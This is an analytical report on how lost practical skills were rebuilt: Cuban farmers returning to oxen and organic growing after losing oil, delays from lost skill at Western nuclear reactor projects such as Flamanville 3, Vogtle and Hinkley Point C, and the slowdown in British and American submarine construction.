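City dwellers began growing vegetables on vacant land, often in raised beds filled with compost. *The paradox of Cuban agriculture* (Altieri and Funes-Monzote, 2012) reports 383,000 urban farms on 50,000 hectares, producing more than 1.5 million tons of vegetables a year. It gives the best farms' yield as 20 kilograms per square metre and converts this to 100 tons per hectare, but the correct figure is 200. Its totals give an average of about 3 kilograms per square metre.

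That harvest comes to about 370 grams a day for each of Cuba's 11 million people. Vegetables are mostly water, so this would supply only about 100 kilocalories, a small part of what Cubans had lost. The gardens were more valuable for their vitamins.

The government also broke up the state farms, which in 1989 had held 78 per cent of the arable land. From 1993 it turned most of them into cooperatives whose members worked state land and shared the proceeds. In 1994 it let farmers sell whatever they produced beyond their state quotas at market prices. Suárez and colleagues found that a tractor was usually cheaper than oxen above about 25 hectares, so the old skill of working oxen was much more useful on the smaller farms than it would have been on a vast state farm.

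By 2006 private peasants had a quarter of Cuba's farmland and produced over 65 per cent of its food, according to Altieri and Funes-Monzote, who credit ecological methods and the exchange of know-how between farmers. Better incentives probably also explain much of the peasants' success.

Cuba had also rationed food since 1962, giving every household a basic basket at low prices. The government extended the system during the Special Period. Rationing spread the shortage across households and probably helped to prevent a famine.

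### Hunger and illness

*Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* reviews surveys from Havana and the city of Cienfuegos, in which average intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. Another estimate is a fall from 3,052 to 2,099 between 1989 and 1993. On either estimate, Cubans ate about a third less while walking and cycling more. Adults lost about 5 kilograms on average.

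In late 1991 Cubans began to lose their central vision or the feeling in their hands and feet. By early 1994 doctors had recorded more than 50,000 cases of this neuropathy, or nerve damage. Investigators linked it mainly to a lack of B vitamins, made worse by smoking, though some suspected toxins as well. The epidemic subsided after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population in 1993. The first cases were in Pinar del Río, the tobacco province where the ox tradition was strongest, so knowing how to farm without diesel did not protect people from a poor diet.

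The epidemiologist Manuel Franco and colleagues later reported that in the years after the crisis, deaths from diabetes fell by about half and deaths from coronary heart disease by about a third. They attributed much of this to the weight Cubans had lost and the extra exercise. When people regained the weight, diabetes became more common again.

Several facts make this explanation less certain. Deaths fell most steeply between about 1996 and 2002, after food intake had begun to recover, so the explanation requires a delay of several years between weight loss and the fall in deaths. *Lifestyle Risk Factors* also reports that illness from the two diseases kept rising while deaths fell, which could reflect better treatment. Cuba was also a single country with no comparison group. According to *Status of Novel Cardiovascular Risk Factor and Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, an analysis of 1970 to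 2000 still found that Cuban women had the highest coronary death rate in the Americas and Cuban men the third highest.

Even if Franco and colleagues are right, the crisis was not good for Cubans' health overall. By 1993 the death rate among the elderly was 20 per cent higher than in 1982, and any later benefit went to people who had survived the shortage.

### How much food production recovered

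Many environmentalists admire Cuba as a country that lost its oil and learned to feed itself organically. Altieri and Funes-Monzote give the best evidence for this view. They report the following changes in the crops that peasants typically grow:

| | Production, 1988 to 1994 | Production, 1988 to 2007 | Farm chemicals, 1988 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | −65% | +145% | −72% |
| Beans | −77% | +351% | −55% |
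| Roots and tubers | −42% | +145% | −85% |

Cuba's output of these crops passed its former level with far fewer chemicals, but this took more than a decade. Altieri and Funes-Monzote also say that food production per person grew by 4.2 per cent a year from 1996 to 2005, the best rate in Latin America and the Caribbean. But that growth started from the low point of the crisis, and ten years of it adds up to about 50 per cent, just enough to restore the output of a country that had lost a third.

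The recovery also left out much of what Cubans eat. Dennis Avery of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, called the organic success "a lie" because a Cuban vice minister had said in 2007 that the country imported 84 per cent of its basic food basket. Altieri and Funes-Monzote reply that the vice minister's figure covered only rationed food, and calculate from United Nations data that imports made up 16 per cent of all food in 2003.

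Neither percentage is a good measure of whether Cuba could feed itself. The ration consists largely of foods that Cuba imports, such as rice, so 84 per cent is too high for the whole diet. The 16 per cent comes from tables that record food by weight, and a tonne of wheat contains many times as much energy as a tonne of tomatoes, so it probably understates the share of food energy that came from abroad. Altieri and Funes-Monzote themselves say that Cuba kept importing large amounts of cereals, cooking oil, beans and animal feed, and that imports met 55 per cent of its food needs after three hurricanes in 2008.

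Funes-Monzote had been more pessimistic in his doctoral thesis, *Farming like we're here to stay* (2008), where he warned of scarce supplies, large areas of abandoned land and growing food imports. In *Who Will Feed Cuba?* (2016), Spoor and Thiemann found that dependence on imported food was still growing, despite the city gardens and ecological farming.

By 2007 Cuba's food supply had risen to more than 3,200 kilocalories per person a day, above its level before the crisis. Much of that recovery happened because Cuba could buy food abroad again.

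Cubans relearned how to plough with oxen and how to grow vegetables, beans and roots with few chemicals. Cycling and city gardening were new to many who took them up. For years Cubans went without most of their bus journeys and much of their meat and milk. The sugar harvest, which had paid for many of the country's imports, fell from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to little more than 3 million in 1995, even though the government had tried to protect the harvest's fuel supply.

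### Back to tractors

Venezuela began supplying Cuba with oil on easy terms in 2000. It was sending nearly 100,000 barrels a day by 2009, according to *In Cuba, ox may be mightier than tractor* (2009). Altieri and Funes-Monzote complain that Cuban officials support ecological farming in hard times and return to industrial methods whenever they have money. One of their examples is a soybean project in Ciego de Ávila province, with large Brazilian tractors and plans for 544 irrigation machines.

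The number of oxen fell too. About a decade after Edgerton's count of 380,000, an official put the number ready to work at 265,120. In August 2009, with the government short of cash, President Raúl Castro told parliament that new farmers should work "basically with oxen". The news agency IANS (2009) reported plans to train oxherds and blacksmiths and to make ploughs and carts. Cuba had rebuilt its oxen, skills and equipment in the 1990s, but within about ten years it had to start rebuilding part of them again.

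Cuba had too few draft animals when fuel ran short again in 2019. Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019) reports that Los Palacios, a town in Pinar del Río, had 780 pairs of oxen and needed more. The state sugar monopoly planned to add about 8,000 oxen to those already working, according to Havana Times.

### The fuel shortages of 2024 to 2026

Cuba was already short of food before the latest crisis. The USDA Economic Research Service estimated that 12.8 per cent of Cubans fell below 2,100 kilocalories a day in 2023, or 37.8 per cent assuming a lower national income. In October 2024 the national power grid collapsed, and in 2026 a US oil blockade made the fuel shortage much worse. Some Cubans went without electricity for up to 70 hours at a time. By July a litre of diesel cost more than three dollars, about half the average monthly state wage, according to AFP's *Del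 tractor al buey* (2026).

AFP describes Alexander Quesada, a farmer in Artemisa province, near Havana, who had won a tractor for turning a rubbish dump into a farm. The tractor now stands in a shed, and two oxen pull his plough. He used to sell rocket to restaurants but has switched to cassava and sweet potatoes, which people can still afford. His workers told reporters that conditions were harder than in the Special Period (El Día, *Del tractor al buey*, 2026).

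Skill seems to be a smaller obstacle than it was in 1990, at least where oxen never disappeared. Pinar del Río had 16,255 ox teams in 2024, with about five implements per team. Farmers there told a researcher that their main difficulties were feed, harness, theft and the rising cost of animal care, and did not mention a shortage of drivers. Elsewhere it is less clear how many drivers remain. Someone who learned at 25 in 1993 is now 58, and more than a million Cubans have emigrated since 2021.

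Output has fallen anyway. Official figures in CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026) put rice production at 304,000 tonnes in 2018 and 111,000 in 2025. The head of the state farming group said farms had machinery but not enough fuel, and was promoting oxen, windmills and solar pumps. Dozens of owners have put their farms up for sale because they have no fuel for irrigation, tractors or deliveries, according to 14ymedio's *Los guajiros cubanos intentan vender tierras a precio de remate* (2026). Cooperatives in Artemisa are now allowed to import their own fuel, but most members don't have the foreign currency to buy it, Alvarado (2026) reports in *Cooperatives in Artemisa Import Oil, Yet Most Farmers Can't Afford It*.

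Cubans have combined old and new methods of transport. In July, a village in Holguín province took a coffin to the cemetery by ox team because the funeral service had no fuel (Vasquez, 2026, *Funeral Procession in Holguín*). Some Cubans have bought solar-powered Chinese tricycles (López, 2026, *How Cubans are navigating the US oil blockade with rechargeable fans*). Neither helps much in supplying a large city. Gomez (2026) reports in *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* that an ear of corn worth 30 pesos on the farm sells for 200 to 250 in Havana, mostly because of transport costs.

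## Rebuilding nuclear power plant construction in the West

The American, French and British companies that wanted new nuclear power plants in the 2000s had plenty of people who could run a reactor but few who had built one, whereas a Cuban farmer who needed oxen in 1990 could usually find a neighbour who had driven them. EDF, the French state electricity company, poured the first concrete for the Flamanville 3 reactor, on the Normandy coast, in December 2007. It planned to finish in four and a half years, but the reactor reached the grid only in December 2024, after 17 years. Lost skill accounts for part of that delay, though probably not most of it.

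### What disappeared between orders

Britain started building Sizewell B in 1988 and did not start another reactor until December 2018, at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. France started building Civaux 2 in April 1991 and Flamanville 3 more than 16 years later. The United States started building Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in March 2013, about 35 years after it had last started a reactor that eventually operated.

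In 2019 EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong at Flamanville. *La construction de l’EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) draws on interviews with about 70 people and attributes a general loss of skill to disuse and the retirement of experienced specialists. Maintaining the existing reactors had not prevented this loss. EDF's design offices had lost touch with industry and sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet. The factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel that made heavy components had been short of work for years, and its know-how had deteriorated badly. Inspectors were so busy with paperwork that they no longer watched manual work closely. EDF had also forgotten how to run a very large building site, and it didn't appoint a full-time project director until 2015.

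According to *La filière EPR* (2025), by France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, a committee that reviewed EDF's next reactors also found that the specialized firms that used to do site engineering had largely vanished. These firms planned and coordinated the work of the many trades on a site.

The American supplier network shrank too. By the industry's count, about 400 American firms held 900 certificates for making nuclear components around 1980, but by 2008 fewer than 80 firms remained, with under 200 certificates. Vogtle's owners had to buy their reactor vessels from South Korea.

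A supplier network is harder to restore than a team, because each firm decides separately whether to come back. Certification is expensive, and a valve maker is unlikely to pay for it to win one contract. Folz found that some suppliers at Flamanville considered the necessary hiring and investment excessive, partly because they expected no further orders.

### Three projects

| | Planned start-up | Actual or expected start-up | Planned cost | Latest cost |
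|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 2016 and 2017 | July 2023 and April 2024 | about $14bn | about $35bn |
| Flamanville 3 | 2012 | December 2024 | €3.3bn | €13.2bn (2015 prices) |
| Hinkley Point C, first unit | end of 2025 | 2030 | £18bn for both units | £35bn for both (2015 prices) |

Vogtle's two reactors are AP1000s, a design by the American company Westinghouse. In 2012, before the builders had poured any concrete, inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for Unit 3's foundation did not match the licensed design. A Louisiana factory that was new to nuclear work delivered large prefabricated sections late, some with faulty welds or incomplete records. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. Four months later the owners of a twin project in South Carolina, V.C. Summer, abandoned it after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners carried on, but in 2021 inspectors found that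 electricians had run cables for separate safety systems too close together, and crews had to redo much of the work.

Flamanville 3 is an EPR, a large reactor that French and German companies designed together. The €13.2 billion figure covers only construction. The Cour des comptes estimates the cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including financing and other costs. The reactor is also shut down again. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that EDF would shut it for nearly a year from late September to inspect it fully and replace the reactor vessel lid.

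Hinkley Point C will have two EPRs. The first unit was delayed from 2025 to 2027 and then to around 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*. In February 2026 EDF settled on 2030 and raised the budget above its previous range, according to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* attributes the latest year of delay to electromechanical work, the installation of pipes, cables and machinery inside the finished buildings.

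### Welds that failed

Welding is the clearest evidence of lost skill. Flamanville's most expensive failure involved the main steam pipes, some of which come under a rule called "break preclusion". The safety case for these pipes is based on the assumption that they cannot burst, and it includes no protection in case they do, so their welds have to be exceptionally good. Contractors made the welds between 2013 and 2016, and in early 2017 it emerged that they fell short. EDF could repair about 50 of them, but another eight were very hard to reach because they passed through the wall of the reactor building. EDF first proposed to prove that these eight were sound enough, and later proposed to repair them after the reactor had started. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, rejected both proposals. In October 2019 EDF postponed loading the fuel by three years, to the end of 2022.

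ASN blamed the defects on poorly qualified welding processes, a lack of expertise in using them, and EDF's weak supervision of its contractors. A French parliamentary report also attributed the defects partly to a loss of industrial skill.

Ordinary welds were also defective. In 2012 EDF found that the brackets supporting the crane under the reactor's dome had numerous defects, although they had passed inspection. Another company had to design and make new brackets that were easier to weld, which caused a delay of more than 12 months. So people had lost skill in both making and checking welds, and each loss made the other more damaging. Folz also found a shortage of qualified welders.

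The vessel lid combined several of these problems. In November 2010 its maker, Areva, found defects in 80 per cent of the welds that attach fittings to it, and the repairs took until 2015. Meanwhile, tests showed that the steel, forged at Le Creusot in 2006, contained patches with too much carbon. ASN accepted the lid only for a limited time, so EDF is now replacing it. *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026) is critical of EDF, but it fairly points out that the regulator had warned EDF of serious quality problems at the Creusot forge in 2005, a year before the lid was made there.

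### From the first reactor to the second

Building the same reactor twice should show whether a workforce is learning. Executives and officials have said that Vogtle 4 cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Vogtle 3. That figure depends partly on how the owners divided shared costs between the units, but start-up testing also went faster. The main heated test before fuelling took about three months at Unit 3 and six weeks at Unit 4. The time from first chain reaction to commercial service fell from nearly five months to two and a half. EDF has reported that crews at Hinkley Point do the same work 20 to 30 per cent faster on the second unit, but that claim is mostly about concrete and steel, and the machinery has caused the latest delay.

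Nuclear crews seem to learn about as fast as the wartime shipbuilders at Henry Kaiser's Richmond shipyard, who needed about 20 per cent less labour per ship each time their total output doubled. But the shipyard's total output doubled eight times in the 1940s, while a nuclear site's usually doubles only once, with the second reactor.

The calendar shows no improvement at all:

| Site | Milestones | First unit | Second unit |
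|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle | first concrete to commercial service | 125 months | 125 months |
| Taishan, China | first concrete to commercial service | 110 months | 113 months |
| Hinkley Point C | first concrete to dome in place | 60 months | 67 months |

Folz's account of Taishan, where a Chinese state company and EDF built two EPRs, suggests why. The builders took parts from the second reactor to replace broken components in the first, so breakages never delayed the first for long. They probably moved crews from the second to the first for the same reason. The second reactor fell behind and caught up later, using what the builders had learned from testing the first. The pandemic also slowed Hinkley's second unit early on. A government that judged relearning only by completion dates would therefore miss most of it.

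Few of the people who gained experience at Vogtle could use it on another reactor. The site had employed about 9,000 workers at its peak, and when Unit 4 entered service in April 2024, no other large reactor was under construction in the United States. Electricians and pipefitters took other building work. The cancellation of V.C. Summer had already put about 5,000 people out of work at once in 2017. Some of them found work at Vogtle, but only because it was short of labour at the time.

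Hinkley's workers can move on to Sizewell C, on the Suffolk coast, which will have two more EPRs. Its design is 85 per cent the same as Hinkley's, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's report *Sizewell C* (2026). The committee expects the plant to cost between £40.5 billion and £47.7 billion and to be complete between 2039 and 2043. It also points out that nobody has built a comparable plant on time and on budget.

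Learning between sites has been less reliable than learning on one site. Areva had started an EPR at Olkiluoto, in Finland, two years before Flamanville, and Areva and EDF set up joint engineering teams so that the French site could benefit. But the companies were rivals for export contracts, and Folz found that few lessons reached Flamanville. Olkiluoto entered regular service in April 2023, 13 years late.

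### Unfinished designs, regulation and finance

All these projects also had problems that even a practised workforce would have struggled with. The most serious was starting construction before the design was ready. When EDF poured the first concrete at Flamanville, its managers believed engineers had finished 40 per cent of the design work, or about two million of an expected five million hours. The total later grew to about 22 million hours, so the true share was nearer 9 per cent. Engineers went on to make some 4,500 changes, and crews had to rip out and redo finished work.

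Hinkley Point had the same problem even though EPRs were already under construction elsewhere. The project's managing director, Stuart Crooks, said in January 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 substantial design changes, which increased the amount of steel by 35 per cent and concrete by 25 per cent. He also said that rebuilding the workforce and supply chain after a 20-year pause had been very hard. The two problems are difficult to separate, because a workforce with recent experience of building British reactors would have known the British rules.

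Folz reports EDF's own attempt to divide up the extra cost of Flamanville, as the company estimated it in 2015. The last column combines his two sets of figures:

| Cause | Contracts | Engineering | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger quantities and added work | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| New regulation | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| The delay itself | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% | 31% |

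He calls the breakdown imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Even so, EDF had a strong incentive to blame its regulator, yet it attributed only about a seventh of the overrun to new rules. Most of the cost of lost skill must fall in the last two rows, which make up just over half of the overrun. But those rows also include accidents and early problems that any builder of a new design would have had, so half is closer to an upper limit on lost skill's share than to an estimate of it. Most of the quantities in the first row were there from the start, but EDF had failed to count them.

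Finance is a weaker explanation of the delays. Interest made up nearly a fifth of EDF's estimate of Flamanville's full cost, but it accumulated because construction took so long. EDF's Chinese partner at Hinkley Point stopped contributing money in late 2023, when the plant was already years behind schedule. The Public Accounts Committee's complaint about Sizewell C suggests that construction failures also make financing harder. After so many of them, the best terms the government could get left consumers and taxpayers with most of the risk.

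American costs were also rising long before the industry lost its construction skills. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that the cost of a standard American plant more than doubled between 1976 and 1987, when dozens were under construction. Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. French construction times were getting longer too. Paluel 1, the first reactor of an earlier type, entered service 100 months after first concrete. Chooz B1, the first of the next type, took 142 months just to reach fuel loading. The Western industry was therefore getting slower and more expensive while it still had its skills, and it would probably have struggled with the new designs even if it had kept them.

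### Builders who never stopped

China has built reactors steadily since about 2000, and several other sites were active at the same time as Taishan. Folz thinks this continuity gave the country a growing pool of qualified welders. Taishan's managers were on site from the first day until the end. The reactors still took more than twice the planned 52 months and cost 60 per cent more than budgeted. One later had to shut down for a year because of damaged fuel.

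China's first AP1000 reactor, Sanmen 1, took 113 months from first concrete to commercial service, only a year less than Vogtle 3 in the United States. This gap understates how much lost skill slowed Vogtle. Lost American skill also delayed Sanmen, which had to wait for coolant pumps from a Pennsylvania factory that was struggling to make them work, and the builders at Vogtle could use solutions already worked out at Sanmen. The first Hualong One, a Chinese design built with Chinese suppliers, took less than six years.

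South Korea also kept building, mostly to standard designs, and its construction costs fell over several decades while those of most other countries rose. The cost figures come from the Korean industry, and outsiders can't fully check them. Practice did not prevent every failure. In 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for cables. Replacing the cables helped delay Shin Kori 3, which took more than eight years to build.

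### How much of the delay lost skill explains

Fuel loading is the best milestone for comparing French and Chinese sites, because EDF sometimes delayed commercial service when it had surplus electricity. EDF's original plan for Flamanville implied loading fuel about 45 months after first concrete, but loading happened after 197 months, about 150 months late.

| Reactor | Builders | Months to fuel loading |
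|---|---|---|
| Chooz B1 (first of its type) | in practice | 142 |
| Civaux 2 (last of the same type) | in practice | 98 |
| Taishan 1 (EPR) | in practice | 102 |
| Flamanville 3 (EPR) | out of practice | 197 |

If Flamanville had gone as fast as Taishan 1, it would have loaded fuel 95 months sooner, cutting the delay by 63 per cent. Lost skill can't have caused all of that difference, because Taishan had other advantages. Its builders started two years later and could learn from European mistakes, and they had more space and a different regulator. Chooz B1 may be a fairer comparison, since EDF built it in France as the first of a new type. Matching its time would have cut the delay by 55 months, or 37 per cent. However, the EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete, so even EDF's builders of the 1980s would probably have taken longer over it. But EDF also had too many power stations when it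 was building Chooz, so it had little reason to hurry.

Adding up the delays from individual failures at Flamanville gives a third estimate, of just over five years. Bad concrete work and missing reinforcement delayed the plant by about 3 months, faults in the reactor building's steel lining by 11, the crane brackets by at least 12 and the steam pipe welds by 36. Lost skills may account for less than the total, because some of these delays overlapped with other problems and experienced builders also make bad welds.

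Together, the estimates suggest that lost skill delayed Flamanville by roughly four to six years, a third to a half of its total delay. Most of the rest came from a timetable that no builder could have met. Folz observes that EDF's 54-month timetable bore no relation to its own recent experience. EDF had records of how long Chooz and Civaux took to build, so one could also count the bad timetable as lost skill, which would raise the share considerably. But Areva was offering Finland an EPR in 48 months, and companies that build regularly also make optimistic bids.

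There is no equally good comparison for Vogtle or Hinkley Point.

### The new programmes

France plans six EPR2s, a simplified version of the EPR, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. The estimated cost has risen from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices before the first nuclear concrete has been poured, according to nuclear-news' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France's auditor warns* (2026). Construction is due to start in 2027. EDF is relying on learning to reduce costs, and its late-2023 estimate had the second pair costing 23 per cent less than the first and the third pair 7 per cent less than the second. Under the schedule used for that estimate, the sixth reactor would start up in January 2044. In the early 1980s, France was connecting several reactors to the grid each year.

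The French nuclear industry has forecast its staffing needs in 84 trades. It expects its core activities to grow from 125,000 full-time jobs in 2023 to 155,000 in 2033, and it plans to recruit 60,000 people for them, half to replace those who retire or leave. Across the wider industry, it plans to recruit 100,000. In 2021 the industry set up a body to coordinate training. EDF has had a plan to restore quality, called Excell, since 2019. By 2023 about 54 per cent of EDF's direct suppliers had put the plan into practice, but only 19 per cent of the firms that supply them had. Those smaller firms often didn't know how much they would be asked to make, or when.

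The review committee doubted that French workers would be enough and expected EDF to need experienced people from abroad. It also called EDF's hope of coordinating the Penly site itself "unrealistic". EDF has since teamed up with Technip Energies, an engineering company that will support construction management across the programme, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF teams up with Technip Energies for EPR2 delivery* (2026). This should be quicker than rebuilding site engineering within EDF, though it leaves EDF dependent on a supplier for the skill it lost.

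In Britain, a 2024 skills plan called for about 40,000 more nuclear workers by 2030, including workers for submarines, and Sizewell C has promised 1,500 apprenticeships. In the United States, President Donald Trump ordered in May 2025 that ten large reactors be under construction by 2030 and that federal departments expand nuclear apprenticeships. That October, his government and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. The Department of Energy had estimated in 2024 that tripling American nuclear capacity by 2050 would take about 375,000 more workers, most of them in construction and manufacturing. American companies are also reopening closed plants such as Palisades, in Michigan, but this mainly requires operators and repair crews, whom the country still has.

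Timing may matter as much as the number of recruits. In the French forecast, demand for pipe welders grows later than demand for concrete workers, because welders start once the buildings are up. At Penly that will probably be in the 2030s, a decade after the last steam pipe repairs at Flamanville. Repairs to older reactors will keep some pipe welders in practice, but France has few welders to spare even for that work. When corrosion shut many of its reactors in 2022, EDF brought in about a hundred welders from the United States and Canada.

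## Rebuilding submarine and warship construction

In 2003, long before EDF borrowed North American welders in 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence asked Electric Boat, a yard in Groton, Connecticut, to help finish designing HMS *Astute*. The nuclear-powered submarine was already more than three years late. Britain had gone so long without designing a submarine that it had lost much of the skill. The United States never stopped building submarines, but ordered very few in the 1990s and is now struggling to build more.

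### What Britain lost between Vanguard and Astute

Britain builds its nuclear submarines at one yard, in Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The yard laid down the last of four Vanguard-class missile submarines in February 1993 and did not lay down *Astute*, an attack submarine, until January 2001. Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. According to RAND's 2011 study of the *Astute* programme, nearly 20 years had passed since engineers designed the Vanguard class. Some of the remaining designers had worked on surface ships in the meantime, but those ships were much simpler and continued to take up designers' time after work on *Astute* began.

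The government gave up some of its own skills, partly by choice. For earlier submarines, the ministry's engineers had drawn up the initial designs, and about 50 of its staff had overseen the work at Barrow. For *Astute*, the government handed the design to private industry and cut its staff at the yard to four. It assumed that experienced officials would move to industry with the work, but many had already retired or changed careers. GEC-Marconi, which won the contract in 1997, had never designed a submarine. It also based its design team outside London, far from the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard class.

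The ministry had expected to reuse many parts from older submarines, but the suppliers that made them had also left the business when orders stopped. Working methods at the Barrow yard had not advanced. Workers used pipes no longer than two metres, the longest that one person could carry into the hull, so they had to make many extra welds.

New design software caused further delay. Officials expected it to save labour, but it needed extensive adaptation for submarines, and few British designers had used anything like it. The contract also paid the yard by how much pipe, cable and ventilation it installed, so crews installed equipment before the design was complete and later had to rip some of it out. *Astute* was 57 months late, and the contract cost £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, more than the original price.

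RAND doesn't estimate how much of *Astute*'s delay came from lost skill. The first American Virginia-class submarine, which Electric Boat delivered in 2004, took only four months longer than its 84-month target (Defense One, 2023). The United States kept designing and building attack submarines after the Cold War, which probably explains part of the difference. But Britain had also given *Astute*'s design to a company new to submarines, so the boat would probably have been late even without the long gap.

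### What Electric Boat could teach

About 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat worked on *Astute*. Roughly a dozen moved to Barrow, and the others worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced many of the detailed drawings and helped write the programme's first master plan. They also taught the yard's workers to stand hull sections on end and fit them out before joining them. One of the Electric Boat staff eventually became the project director.

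Design work began to progress, and the yard launched *Astute* in June 2007. Electric Boat shares the credit with the ministry, which renegotiated the contract in 2003 and later raised its staff at Barrow to more than 30. The arrangement also depended on an allied government willing to share submarine technology. Electric Boat probably had designers to spare in 2003, when it had finished most of the Virginia-class design and had not yet started on the next class.

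Britain failed to use some of the skill it still had. The shipyard at Barrow had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years. After *Astute*'s launch, an oil pump failed and damaged two of the submarine's turbine generators. Workers at the Plymouth dockyard, which refits Britain's submarines, had tested submarines much more recently, but a different company ran the dockyard and nobody brought them in to help at Barrow. RAND thinks the Plymouth workers could have prevented some of the problems.

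Most of the later boats took longer than the first:

| Submarine | Keel laid | Entered service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astute* | January 2001 | August 2010 | 9.6 |
| *Ambush* | October 2003 | March 2013 | 9.4 |
| *Artful* | March 2005 | March 2016 | 11.0 |
| *Audacious* | March 2009 | September 2021 | 12.5 |
| *Anson* | October 2011 | August 2022 | 10.9 |
| *Agamemnon* | July 2013 | September 2025 | 12.2 |

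These dates are a poor measure of how much the workforce learned. In 2010 the government deliberately slowed the programme so that Barrow would not run out of work before the next class of missile submarines, and that class later took workers and space from the last Astutes. Slower building raised the cost of each boat but prevented a second gap in construction. People whom RAND interviewed around 2010 also complained that the yard was not applying lessons from the first boat to later ones, which suggests that it learned less than it could have.

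### American orders and American output

In the mid-1980s the US Navy ordered three or four attack submarines a year. Between 1991 and 1998 it ordered three in total. The fleet shrank from 98 attack submarines in 1987 to 49 at the start of the 2026 fiscal year, and the Navy wants 66. From 2011 to 2024 it ordered two Virginia-class submarines a year, but the yards have never built them that fast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Since 2022 the yards have built 1.1 or 1.2 a year. The eventual target is 2.33 a year, to clear the backlog and replace the three to five submarines the United States has promised to sell to Australia.

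Each ship also takes longer to build. Labs, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress in *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs* (2026) that destroyers and submarines took five or six years in the 2000s and now take nine or ten. Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest cause in recent years. A generation of experienced workers has retired or soon will, and the yards have had trouble hiring and keeping replacements.

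The tonnage of submarines under construction at the yards has also grown by more than 70 per cent since 2014, largely because the Navy is building a new class of missile submarine, the Columbia, alongside the Virginias. The yards never lost the skill altogether, as Barrow nearly did, but they have had to spread their experienced workers across more work.

The first Columbia-class submarine is the Navy's highest-priority shipbuilding project. Its expected delivery date has moved several times, according to Defense One, a 2024 GAO report, and *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testimony by Oakley (2026), who directs GAO's work on defence purchasing. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) gives the latest dates.

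| Date of estimate | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | April 2027, six months ahead of the contract |
| April 2024 | October 2028 to February 2029 |
| April 2026 | at least 18 months late, so April 2029 or later |
| Spring 2026, at the pace of work at that time | 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2028 |

Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, calculated the 2030 date. At the pace of February to April 2026, the remaining work would have taken about four years. The Navy and Electric Boat set out to double the pace and did so by 20 July, with the help of round-the-clock shifts, higher wages and faster delivery of parts. By November the pace was nearly 2.5 times what it had been early in the year. These figures count "earned hours", which are the hours the plan allows for the tasks crews have finished, not the hours they worked. At 2.5 times the pace, four years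 of work takes about 19 months, so delivery in 2028 is possible if the final testing goes well.

Total hours worked on submarines have grown more slowly, from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026, according to *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026). Inexperienced workers need more hours for the same job, so this rise of about 30 per cent doesn't mean that the yards will finish 30 per cent more submarines. The Navy also expects to receive four Virginias within 14 months, but that figure overstates the annual rate. The first two arrived at the end of 2025 and the others are due by mid-January 2027, so the yards delivered none for most of 2026.

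### Hiring and keeping shipyard workers

GAO's 2022 assessment, reported in the South China Morning Post, attributed part of the Virginia programme's rising costs to less experienced workers. Little published data measures how much less a new worker produces. Attrition matters because a shipyard loses a worker's training when that worker leaves. At Electric Boat and at Bath Iron Works, which builds destroyers, fewer than 10 per cent of workers now quit each year. At Ingalls, in Mississippi, the rate has fallen to around 15 per cent.

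Those rates are still high for ships that take nine years to build. If 15 per cent of a workforce left each year, and everyone were equally likely to leave, only 23 per cent of those who started a ship would still be there to finish it. At 10 per cent, the share would be 39 per cent. Newcomers probably leave more often than veterans, so a yard keeps more of its experience than these figures suggest, but it trains many people who leave before they can contribute much.

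Low pay is one reason people leave. Shipyard representatives told GAO that low wages made it hard to hire and keep skilled workers, and Navy officials said that newer workers could earn about the same in less strenuous jobs. The Navy changed its submarine contracts in April 2025 to pay for higher wages, and one builder said that recruitment and retention had already improved. Ingalls has since agreed to raise wages by 18 per cent immediately and by a total of 40 to 45 per cent over five years. But when one yard raised wages with the Navy's help, a nearby yard building ships for the Coast Guard lost several workers to it within two weeks. Higher pay at one yard can therefore speed up one programme while slowing another.

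The Department of Defense has spent more than $10 billion since 2018 on expanding the submarine industry, including suppliers, equipment and training. Oakley found that the department could not say how much more it would need. When GAO examined 15 of the largest investments, the department had fully documented its goals and progress for only a few. Output has grown slowly so far, which could mean that the money has been ineffective or that it needs more time. The department's records are too incomplete to show which explanation is right.

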